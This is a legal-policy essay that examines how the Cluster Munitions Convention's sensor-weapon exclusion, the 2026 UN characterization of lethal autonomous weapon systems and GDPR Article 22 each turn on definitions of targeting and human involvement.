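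According to the Acronym Institute, 107 governments adopted the convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It now has 112 states parties, which do not include the United States, Russia or Ukraine.

Article 2(2), which the Parliament of Australia reproduces, defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions" that each weigh less than 20 kg. This general definition sets no minimum number of submunitions, so it covers a shell with only two. Because of the weight limit, a bomb that released three unguided 25 kg charges would fall outside the treaty, even if the charges had no safety features.

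The article then lists exclusions, the simplest of which are for munitions that dispense flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff (material that confuses radar) and for those that produce electrical or electronic effects. Another covers munitions designed "exclusively" for air defence. This purpose test is stricter than "primarily" in the mines protocol, because a missile also designed to hit ground targets would not qualify.

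Article 1 adds that the convention "does not apply to mines". A container that scatters anti-vehicle mines is therefore subject only to the weaker rules of the CCW, however many mines it holds.

### The five conditions

Article 2(2)(c) contains the exclusion for weapons with sensors. A munition qualifies only if it meets all five conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
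3. Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Docherty (2009), in *Cluster Munitions and International Humanitarian Law*, calls these "specific and cumulative technical criteria". The first three mainly limit how widely the explosions spread, and the last two limit what remains on the ground. The weight condition probably helps with both, since a shell or bomb has room for only a few heavy submunitions.

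The article also says the munition must have these five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". It is unclear whether this purpose is a sixth condition. On one reading, it only explains the list, so a weapon that meets all five conditions is excluded from the ban whatever it does in practice. On another, a weapon that meets all five but still has indiscriminate effects over a wide area remains banned.

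Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) omits the purpose clause, which makes the second reading hard to defend in a Canadian court. The Act also changes "contains" to "designed to contain", so a bomb built for twelve submunitions and loaded with eight meets the treaty's first condition but not the Canadian version of it.

### Three weapons measured against the conditions

The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are similar sensor-fuzed artillery shells. The crew fires the shell at an area where they expect armoured vehicles, and the shell releases two submunitions over that area. Each submunition scans the ground as it falls and fires downwards if its sensors detect a vehicle. If they detect nothing, the submunition is supposed to destroy itself.

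The American CBU-105, a bomb made by Textron Systems, works on the same principle but carries many more submunitions. It holds ten BLU-108 canisters, each containing four small warheads called skeet, 40 in total.

| Condition | SMArt 155 | BONUS | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 | No: 40 |
| More than 4 kg each | Yes | Yes: about 6.5 kg | No: about 3.4 kg |
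| Designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Conditions met | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Result | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Banned |

If the drafters had asked only for a sensor and the two safety features, the CBU-105 would have qualified.

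The CBU-105's maker might try to count its submunitions differently. If each canister is a separate munition, it contains only four submunitions and meets the exclusion's first condition, though the skeet are still too light. If the canisters are the submunitions, there are ten, one too many for the exclusion. But each canister weighs about 29 kg, above the 20 kg limit in the general definition, so on this count the CBU-105 would not be a cluster munition at all. The treaty prevents that result by defining an explosive submunition as one that works by detonating an explosive charge. The canisters don't qualify because they work by releasing the skeet, which then detonate.

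A self-destruct device alone does not qualify a weapon for the exclusion either. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) describes the French F.1 "Ogre" artillery shell, which has 63 submunitions that each weigh 244 g and have a self-destruct device. The shell fails at least the conditions on number and weight. France withdrew it from service when the convention was signed.

### Making states argue for each exclusion

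Brian Rappert, an academic, and Richard Moyes, who worked for the campaign group Landmine Action, have described how the negotiators arrived at this definition. In earlier debates, critics of a weapon had to prove that it caused unacceptable harm, and governments could answer that the problem lay with older or badly used models. In the Oslo Process, the talks that led to the 2008 convention, the draft definition instead started with all munitions that release explosive submunitions, and any government that wanted to keep one had to argue for an exclusion.

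A government seeking an exclusion had to show that its weapon did not cause the humanitarian harm that cluster munitions cause, and military usefulness was not enough. nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Cluster Munitions* likewise describes the burden of proof as shifting to states that opposed a comprehensive ban. Several governments proposed easier exclusions, based on a single feature such as reliability or a low number of submunitions, or on a less demanding combination of features, but the final text required more than any of these proposals.

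The 2008 ban covers any new kind of cluster munition from the start unless an exclusion applies. This kind of definition is better suited to new inventions than the word "contact" in the 1907 convention on sea mines.

A weakness of the method is that the exclusions reflect who took part. Germany, France and Sweden, where the two excluded shells are made, were at the talks, and the United States was not. This probably helps explain why the thresholds fit European products but not an American competitor. However, a limit on numbers also has a humanitarian justification, since 40 submunitions can hit more things, and leave more duds, than two.

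Some governments want to use the same method for autonomous weapons. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records Ireland's proposal to start with a broad definition and agree later on which systems to exclude. Austria also wanted a broad definition and pointed out that this would not mean banning everything it covered. Legislators who exclude simple software from a definition of AI could also use this method, by asking why each kind of software is harmless rather than how simple it is.

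### Design claims and the evidence from Yemen

The last three conditions concern what a submunition is "designed" to do and what it is "equipped with". Article 2 sets no maximum failure rate and requires no test, whereas the 1996 mines protocol limits how many anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct.

The drafters had reason to avoid setting a maximum failure rate. A rival proposal was to permit cluster munitions with a failure rate below 1%, but the United Nations introduction to the convention notes that failure rates in combat rarely match those in tests. A manufacturer's figure would have been hard to challenge until the weapon was in use.

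The CBU-105 is a good example. US export law allowed transfers only of cluster munitions that failed less than 1% of the time, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2016). In May 2011, the Pentagon's arms sales agency issued guidance that the CBU-105 and a close variant were the only cluster munitions with a compliant submunition, as Human Wrongs Watch's *Yemen* (2015) reports. Textron, the manufacturer, promised two self-destruct modes and a timed deactivation, "leaving a clean battlefield", in an information sheet quoted by Truthout.

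A coalition led by Saudi Arabia used the weapon in Yemen from 2015. A photograph taken after an attack on 27 April that year at al-Amar, in the north, shows a canister with all four skeet still attached. A later photograph from the same area shows a canister with two skeet attached. These skeet had failed to separate, and neither self-destruct mode had destroyed them. Human Rights Watch found similar failures at a second location.

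Human Rights Watch (2015) identified the remnants of two CBU-105s from the first photographs. Two bombs carry 80 skeet, so if no other bombs fell there, four failures would be a 5% failure rate, five times the American limit. This is not a reliable estimate for the weapon as a whole, because investigators notice the canisters that fail and nobody has published a count of all the skeet dropped in Yemen. If the same fault occurred in one canister out of every ten bombs, that fault alone would produce a failure rate of exactly 1%.

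The photographs show a fault that tests on individual skeet could miss, because a jammed canister disables four at once. Age does not obviously explain the failures, since the casing of a CBU-105 used near a cement factory in February 2016 was marked as produced in July 2012.

The treaty bans the CBU-105 because of the number and weight of its submunitions, so the weapon would be banned even if it never failed. The evidence from Yemen matters more for SMArt 155 and BONUS, the two weapons the treaty allows. It shows that a weapon can have the required safety features on paper and still leave live explosives behind, though it does not show that either of these two is unreliable. The treaty describes a self-destruction mechanism as one that "secures the destruction" of the munition, and a lawyer could argue that a mechanism that often fails does not do this. But the treaty requires no test,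 so the main evidence would still come from the manufacturer.

The limit on the number of submunitions provides some protection if the safety features fail. A hundred BONUS shells release 200 submunitions, and a failure rate of 5% would leave ten duds. A hundred Ogre shells release 6,300, so even a rate of 1% would leave 63. An inspector can also count and weigh submunitions without relying on test results. But the limit applies to each munition, and the definition doesn't restrict how many shells an army fires.

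### Does the exclusion approve autonomous targeting?

A mine and a BONUS submunition both explode when their sensors detect something, without anyone deciding at that moment to fire. The best reason for treating them differently is that a mine may wait for years, whereas a BONUS submunition searches for seconds, over a place the crew has just chosen. If the same submunition were designed to land and wait for a vehicle, it would be an anti-vehicle mine, and the cluster munitions convention would not apply to it.

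The sensor also makes the weapon less dangerous than an ordinary cluster munition, whose submunitions explode wherever they fall. For negotiators worried about explosions over a wide area, a submunition that fires only at a vehicle was a clear improvement.

However, states were comparing these weapons with unguided submunitions, not with a person choosing the target. The third condition requires a submunition to "detect and engage" a target object, but it does not require the object to be military or limit how often the sensor may be wrong. A submunition that mistook buses for armoured vehicles could still meet this condition. The GGE's 2025 draft text describes autonomous weapons in very similar words, as weapons that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Critics can therefore object that in 2008 states accepted autonomous targeting as a safeguard without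 examining whether it was dangerous.

The objection is a fair criticism of the test, which concerned area effects and duds and so gave nobody a reason to ask whether a machine should select targets. But it goes too far if it treats the exclusion as permission, because a weapon outside the definition is still subject to the general rules of international humanitarian law. Governments could now regulate SMArt 155 as an autonomous weapon without contradicting the convention.

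A more practical problem is that the five conditions do not limit how long a submunition may search. They require a self-destruction mechanism but set no deadline for it. Suppose a missile releases nine drones of 5 kg each, and each drone flies for an hour looking for one vehicle to attack. If the drones had electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation, the missile could meet all five conditions. Someone who wanted to ban it would have to argue from the purpose clause that drones searching so widely cause the "indiscriminate area effects" that the exclusion is meant to avoid.

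The word "object" may limit the exclusion in another way. The treaty does not define it, but IHL usually distinguishes objects from persons, so a drone that targeted individual people would arguably fail the third condition.

The definition does not seem to have been a priority at the parties' third review conference, in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. The presidency's draft, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), proposed no change to Article 2. It stated that "all cluster munitions, without exceptions, are prohibited", which is consistent with the treatment of BONUS because a weapon that meets the five conditions is legally not a cluster munition. The draft again gave wide area effects and unexploded ordnance as the reasons for the ban, and did not mention sensors or autonomy.

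The head of Cambodia's mine clearance agency said that the Third Review Conference had condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that the parties' new five-year plan gives more attention to climate and the environment. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026), from the presidency, covers topics including stockpile destruction, funding and membership. It discusses Lithuania's withdrawal in March 2025, the first by any party, and lists 18 states outside the treaty that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so.

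## The UN characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems

The CCW talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) exist because of autonomous targeting, a feature that helps to exempt some shells from the cluster munitions treaty. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a characterization of these weapons in paragraph 25 of its report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China all accepted the wording, although it binds none of them.

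### Four earlier definitions

Before 2026, some official definitions covered weapons that had been in service for decades, and others covered nothing that existed.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage" targets. Conn (2016) quotes the original 2012 wording, which expressly included weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the directive's separate definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive thus defines autonomous weapons by their capability and semi-autonomous weapons by their intended purpose. Another clause exempts mines from the directive.

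The ICRC's similar definition does not exempt mines. In 2015 the ICRC explained that "select" includes "search for or detect, identify, track", so a mine whose fuse detects a footstep arguably selects its target.

China's 2018 position paper listed five features that a weapon must have to count as a lethal autonomous weapon system. It must be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. An old pressure mine has all of these features except the ability to learn. No army would want a weapon with all five. China said in the same year that it would support a ban on using such weapons, but under this definition the ban would not have stopped any army from using a weapon it already had.

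British doctrine formerly counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". In 2018 the United Kingdom told the GGE that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, could detect targets within parameters set by its controller but could not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. No weapon of the time met the British test, and Britain later dropped it. A drone controlled by a current AI model might meet it, since these models can work out the steps towards a general goal.

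The table applies the four definitions to existing weapons. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. It compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library and attacks the source of any signal that matches.

| Definition | Pressure mine | Phalanx | Harpy | Missile fired at one chosen radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | No, by exclusion | Yes | Yes | No, semi-autonomous |
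| ICRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China, 2018 | No, it cannot learn | No, the crew can stop it | No, it cannot learn | No |
| Britain's former test | No | No | No | No |

### How the drafts changed

From 2024 the GGE worked on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. These are the main changes to the opening sentence:

| Draft | What the system does | What the system is |
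|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "select and engage" | A weapon system |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | A system |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "an integrated combination" of weapons and components |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Much the same |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | "a functionally integrated combination" |
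| June 2026 | The same three verbs | A combination of weapons and "functionally integrated" components |
| September 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | A combination "operating together" |

The argument over "identify" was partly about the words "and" and "or". If "and" joins the verbs, the characterization covers only weapons that perform all three functions by themselves, so it excludes a weapon if a person performs any one of them. Delegations that wanted to exclude weapons already in lawful use preferred "and", and in 2025 they cited the group's 2019 conclusions in support. Sari points out that the 2019 text uses "or".

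In May 2025 the chair removed "identify," reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it. Some governments objected that the two are separate phases of targeting, and the ICRC, which had once treated identification as part of selection, proposed restoring the word. It has been in the text since December 2025, without a definition. Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates, from detecting that something is there to establishing that it is a lawful target. If identifying a target meant establishing that it is lawful, a government could say that its weapon never does this and is therefore not covered. Under the less demanding meaning that now dominates, a system identifies a target by scanning an area and matching what it finds against a stored profile.

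On 31 August 2026, South Africa proposed the phrase "positively identify" to add certainty and reliability, according to an automatic transcript of that morning's meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The aim was sensible, but "positively" didn't belong in the characterization, because a weapon that often mistook tractors for tanks could then have fallen outside it. Schuett's example of a self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians shows the same mistake. The final text omits "positively".

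The phrase "human operator" changed too. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) referred to intervention "by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". By June 2026 the phrase was "a human operating the system", and the United States then asked for "human being" because "human" is normally an adjective. The new phrase describes what a person is doing rather than the person's job. The drafters also dropped the words "once activated", which had made clear that switching a weapon on does not count as intervention. That is still the only sensible reading, since otherwise no weapon would be autonomous.

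States disagreed about whether the characterization should include the word "lethal". A May 2025 draft defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person, but the chair deleted that definition in September. Russia and the United States wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality, which Russia called an integral part of the group's mandate. On the afternoon of 31 August, the chair tried adding "with lethal force". According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, Panama's delegate asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb without killing them. Brazil suggested "physical force" instead.

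The July 2024 draft had also listed what the characterization did not cover: autonomous systems that are not weapons, manually guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. The list closely resembles the exemptions in the US directive. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), from the British campaign organisation Article 36, agreed with most of the list but objected that mines do fit the description, while acknowledging that other treaties already regulate them. The objection is fair, because mines would need an exclusion only if the definition otherwise covered them. By December 2025 the list had been removed, and no other clause on mines had replaced it.

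### Paragraph 25 as adopted

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, quotes the adopted opening sentence. It has four parts:

- The object is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- The combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", which is a capability test.
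- It can do so "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It does so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Three subparagraphs qualify the sentence. Under subparagraph (a), a weapon is not covered if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target, or "specific group of targets", that it will engage. It is still covered if people have determined only a set of potential targets or the characteristics of those targets.

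Under subparagraph (b), a weapon can still meet the characterization if it is used without causing loss of life, for example to injure people or destroy objects. Under subparagraph (c), the whole paragraph is without prejudice to future understandings. The drafts of subparagraph (c) also provided for later changes and for including or excluding particular types of system.

The final text includes the words "results in loss of life", although four days before its adoption the chair had told Russia's delegate that describing a result would be strange, because nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until after it has been used. The wording works only because "is capable of" comes first, so it applies to weapons that could kill, even if they have not yet done so.

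### Why capability governs

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The characterization does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The chair added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

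India had proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". China wanted to limit the text to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", wording similar to "primarily designed" in the 1996 mines protocol. Its delegate argued that, without a test of primary function, the text would also cover a device that lights up or marks targets on a battlefield and, in extreme circumstances, hits and kills someone.

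The example is weak, because a flare that happens to land on a soldier has not identified or selected that soldier as a target. China's wording would also have excluded far more than flares. A Phalanx is designed primarily to destroy missiles, so it would have been excluded even if it could shoot down a crewed aircraft. The chair responded by citing the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot at aircraft but proved extremely effective against tanks. The chair added that intentions are not always clear.

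A smaller change could have brought the purpose test back by accident. For a few hours on 31 August, the draft described components "that operate together to identify, select and engage a target". Ireland's delegate warned that "to" might refer to what the designers intended. The United Kingdom, Pakistan and Russia also asked for "can" instead, and the final text uses "is capable of".

The chair's statement is not part of paragraph 25, so its status resembles that of Germany's 1996 statement on the word "primarily", which many parties to the mines protocol never repeated. When the chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and its delegate began by saying that Türkiye's remarks were not about paragraph 25. Since no state objected, there is good evidence that the group shared the chair's understanding. But a state that wants a purpose test in a future treaty can still ask for one, because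 subparagraph (c) keeps the wording open.

### A category of targets and a chosen group

The two sentences of subparagraph (a) distinguish choosing a kind of target from choosing specific targets. If an officer tells a weapon to attack any tank in a valley, the characterization covers that weapon, because the officer has set only a category and the weapon selects which tanks to hit. It does not cover a weapon sent against four tanks that an officer has observed at a crossroads, because the officer has chosen that specific group.

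The word "group" caused difficulty. The ICRC feared that a "group of targets" could mean a class, such as tanks in general, and that the exception would then exempt the weapons that worried it most. It proposed "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan raised the same objection, arguing from military practice that commanders normally determine groups by their characteristics, so the second sentence might undo the first. The chair kept "specific group of targets" and argued that "group" would be superfluous if each member had to be specific. Mexico and Austria were happy to drop the word "group".

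The chair's recorded understanding resolves most of this. A specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The first sentence still covers a weapon that searches a category of targets and determines which of them to attack. The phrase "specific target groups" plays a similar role in the US directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons.

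Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose a commander knows that an enemy tank company is hiding in a wood but not how many tanks it has or where they are. The commander has identified a particular formation, but the weapon still has to find each tank and distinguish it from anything else in the wood, such as a forestry vehicle. The chair's example suggests that the weapon would nevertheless be exempt.

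Ireland pointed out that the longer a system operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Brazil wanted the exception to take account of the timing and circumstances of the attack, and the chair proposed that personnel must determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Singapore replied that nobody can determine that moment even for an ordinary torpedo, because the target moves. Türkiye objected that the addition would bring fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves to a target after launch, under the characterization. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement", which several delegations that had disliked "moment" could accept. The understanding that the chair later read out depends only on who determined the targets and does not mention timing.

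Subparagraph (a) also fits poorly with the chair's emphasis on capability, because its second sentence depends on how people decide to use a weapon in a particular attack. The same Harpy is covered if its crew sends it to look for any hostile radar, but exempt if they send it against one radar they have already located. As with Claymore mines, such a test cannot support a ban on stockpiling, because nobody has yet chosen a target for a stockpiled Harpy.

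### Sari's criticisms

The EJIL: Talk! commentary calls the adopted formula "a mixed success". The first of its two main criticisms concerns networks. The earlier phrase "functionally integrated" suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, for example, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" describes a looser connection. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change between attacks. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon system.

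The chair had addressed this on 31 August, saying that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Because delegations did not agree on what the old phrase meant, saying that the new one means the same does little to answer the criticism. The United Arab Emirates thought the old wording was more precise and the new one might be broader. Bangladesh thought "operate together" could create uncertainty for networked systems. Russia, Brazil and Pakistan accepted the phrase because they wanted to cover weapons whose parts are in separate places, and it does cover them.

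The second criticism is that "capable of" makes the network problem larger. Sari argues that the text, read literally, may cover individual parts of a network merely because they could contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to treat things that are not weapons as parts of a weapon. For example, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. This duty might extend to an ordinary surveillance system that could feed data to an autonomous gun.

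The chair's general answer is that capability is what matters, but the grammar of the sentence gives a better answer. The words "is capable of" describe the combination, not each component, so a camera is not a LAWS merely because it could help to find a target. The United States had wanted to make this explicit with the phrase "whose integrated functions enable the system to" identify, select and engage. It remains unclear whether the combination includes a camera that has never sent data to the gun but could do so tomorrow. "Operating together" suggests that the camera is not included until someone connects them, but "capable" could suggest that it already is. A government reviewing its weapons would have to choose between these readings.

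In the longer paper on target selection, Sari also argues against listing three functions. If the definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage by themselves, a weapon could fall outside it because a person approves each target without looking. The July 2024 draft addressed this by including weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", but the clause was later dropped. Sari would return to "select and engage", with identification as part of selection, and ask which tasks people perform and which they leave to the machine. This approach seems better, because a list of three verbs gives a manufacturer three chances to add a token human step, and the adopted text sets no standard for how much a person must do.

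### The text applied to four devices

Sari, like Anderson and colleagues, does not count mines as autonomous weapons because they only react and do not choose anything. This reasoning is persuasive for a mine that explodes under any sufficient weight, but less so for a sea mine such as the Maham-2, which has sensors and can count passing ships. Matching a signal against a stored profile is close to what most delegations now mean by "identify". The person who lays a mine seldom chooses a specific victim, so subparagraph (a) would not exempt it.

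The United States has explained that the talks did not focus on landmines because the amended mines protocol already provides a sound legal framework for them. That may be a good reason to leave landmines out of a future treaty, but it does not show that paragraph 25 omits them. The reason also does not apply to sea mines, which the protocol does not cover. The text therefore probably excludes pressure mines but arguably covers sea mines with sensors.

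The Phalanx gun searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all without input from its crew. The crew sets the parameters but does not pick out each missile, so the crew has determined a category of target and not a specific one. The gun could kill people aboard an aircraft, and subparagraph (b) keeps it within the UN characterization even when it only destroys objects, such as missiles with nobody on board. The characterization also covers the gun when the crew fires it manually, because it is still capable of firing by itself.

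Czechia had warned against a text that would automatically cover defensive systems of this kind, which must react faster than people can. The characterization appears to cover them. Being covered would not make them unlawful, since the prohibitions and restrictions are in other paragraphs, but Czechia could use subparagraph (c) to seek an exemption later.

The Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for any hostile radar, is a nearly perfect example of what the drafters had in mind. Many other loitering munitions have a camera and a pilot who chooses the target. If such a drone cannot attack without the pilot, the characterization does not cover it. If it has an automatic mode, the opening sentence covers it whichever mode the pilot uses, and only subparagraph (a) can exempt a particular attack.

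Some armies use decision-support software that analyses images and other data and recommends targets to an officer. The UN characterization does not cover this software by itself, because it has no weapon and engages no targets. The August 2024 draft might have covered it when connected to a weapon, because the draft included the words "or support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the chair dropped those words in November 2024. Australia said in 2026 that the text was not meant to cover tools that only provide information to a LAWS.

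If the software is connected directly to a gun that fires at whatever the software recommends, the combination falls within the text because it can identify, select and engage a target. It falls outside the text if an officer has to approve each shot, even if the officer takes two seconds over each approval and has never refused one.

### How consensus shaped the definition

The November 2026 review conference gave the GGE another two years to work on an instrument but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair explained that the group had recommended only that the conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria argued at the meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining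 issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the 128. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough to start negotiations.

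Consensus affects the wording of a definition as well as its legal force. The chair told delegations that every added word was "a possible bone of contention" and asked them only whether they could live with the text. Seeking consensus this way favours short, ordinary phrases such as "operating together", which governments can accept without agreeing on exactly what they cover. It also encourages drafters to postpone disputes, as subparagraph (c) does, or to drop a provision. On 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

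More surprisingly, consensus produced a fairly broad definition. Governments that opposed a treaty accepted a text that probably covers weapons they already own, likely because they gave up very little. Pakistan's delegate observed that the paragraph is a characterization and not a definition, and that it does not by itself prohibit, permit or require anything. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. News reports did not always distinguish a characterization from a definition. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the document as "defining" these weapons.

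The duties that accompany the characterization are correspondingly modest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC endorsed the draft of paragraph 25 as "workable and principled", but regretted that there was no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording, "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", comes almost unchanged from the mine treaties.

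The ICRC also wanted to restore an earlier limit under which these weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. It reasoned that other objects can change status. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers and a civilian object again once they get off, and a weapon still searching for it may not detect the change.

If the next two years produce binding rules of this kind, governments will have a reason to reopen paragraph 25. A country that uses the Phalanx can accept a description that includes it as long as the description has no legal consequences. Once the description determines which weapons the country must modify or give up, it will probably ask for an exemption for defensive systems, and perhaps for a return to the phrase "primarily designed".

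## Laws on automated decisions that turn on human involvement

A weapon falls outside the UN characterization if an officer approves every shot, even without looking, because it no longer acts "without intervention by a human being". Several civilian laws on automated decisions have a similar weakness, because they give people rights when software refuses them a loan or a job only if humans played little or no part in the decision. A company can therefore try to avoid the law by adding a reviewer, so legislators and regulators have had to specify how much that reviewer must do.

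### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this kind of restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

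A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person affected, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A human review after the decision is only a safeguard, and does not take the decision outside Article 22 as real human involvement beforehand would.

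The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and "not a token review". A literal reading of "solely", by contrast, would exempt any decision that an employee had confirmed with a click. Article 22 itself does not contain the word "meaningful", but the United Kingdom put it into statute when it replaced its own version of the article in February 2026. A decision there is now solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. This test is clearer than the EU's, but the same reform weakened the restrictions by generally permitting such decisions if the company provides safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records.

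In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for failing to inform drivers properly about automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. This happened between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice.

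Uber has appealed and says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions "first" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). A later review does not make the original suspension a human decision, because a driver reinstated after a week has still lost that week's income from the app.

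### When a credit score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency and then decide for themselves whether to lend. A lender refused a German applicant, who then asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

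The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

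This reading makes it harder to escape the law by dividing a decision between two companies, but it also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on its customers' behaviour. If one bank refuses everyone with a score below a certain level and another treats the score as a minor factor, the same score is an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second. SCHUFA cannot tell which case applies by examining its own software. A Harpy's status under the UN characterization similarly depends on its crew.

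The judgment leaves open a harder case, that of a bank that calculates its own scores. The gap that worried the judges does not exist there, because the bank can explain both the score and the refusal. Even so, the better test is whether the clerk really weighed anything besides the score. One could argue that the clerk's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22 even if the clerk relies heavily on the score, but it would be odd if a bank could escape the article by bringing the calculation in-house.

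### The digital omnibus has not changed the article

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. Its draft replaced the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that companies may make one "only where" an exception applies. It also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

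AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The change from a right to a permission matters less than this objection suggests, because "only where" still forbids automated decisions outside the exceptions. The change to the contract exception has more practical effect. A bank can almost always use a loan officer, so a strict reading of "necessary" would rarely let it automate a refusal. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that a loan officer could make the decision would no longer be an argument against automating it.

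The member states have gone back and forth on Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council's later draft of 27 May (EU Council, 2026) amended the article again. It restored the language of a right, but its explanatory recital kept the point that a decision can be automated even if a human could have made it.

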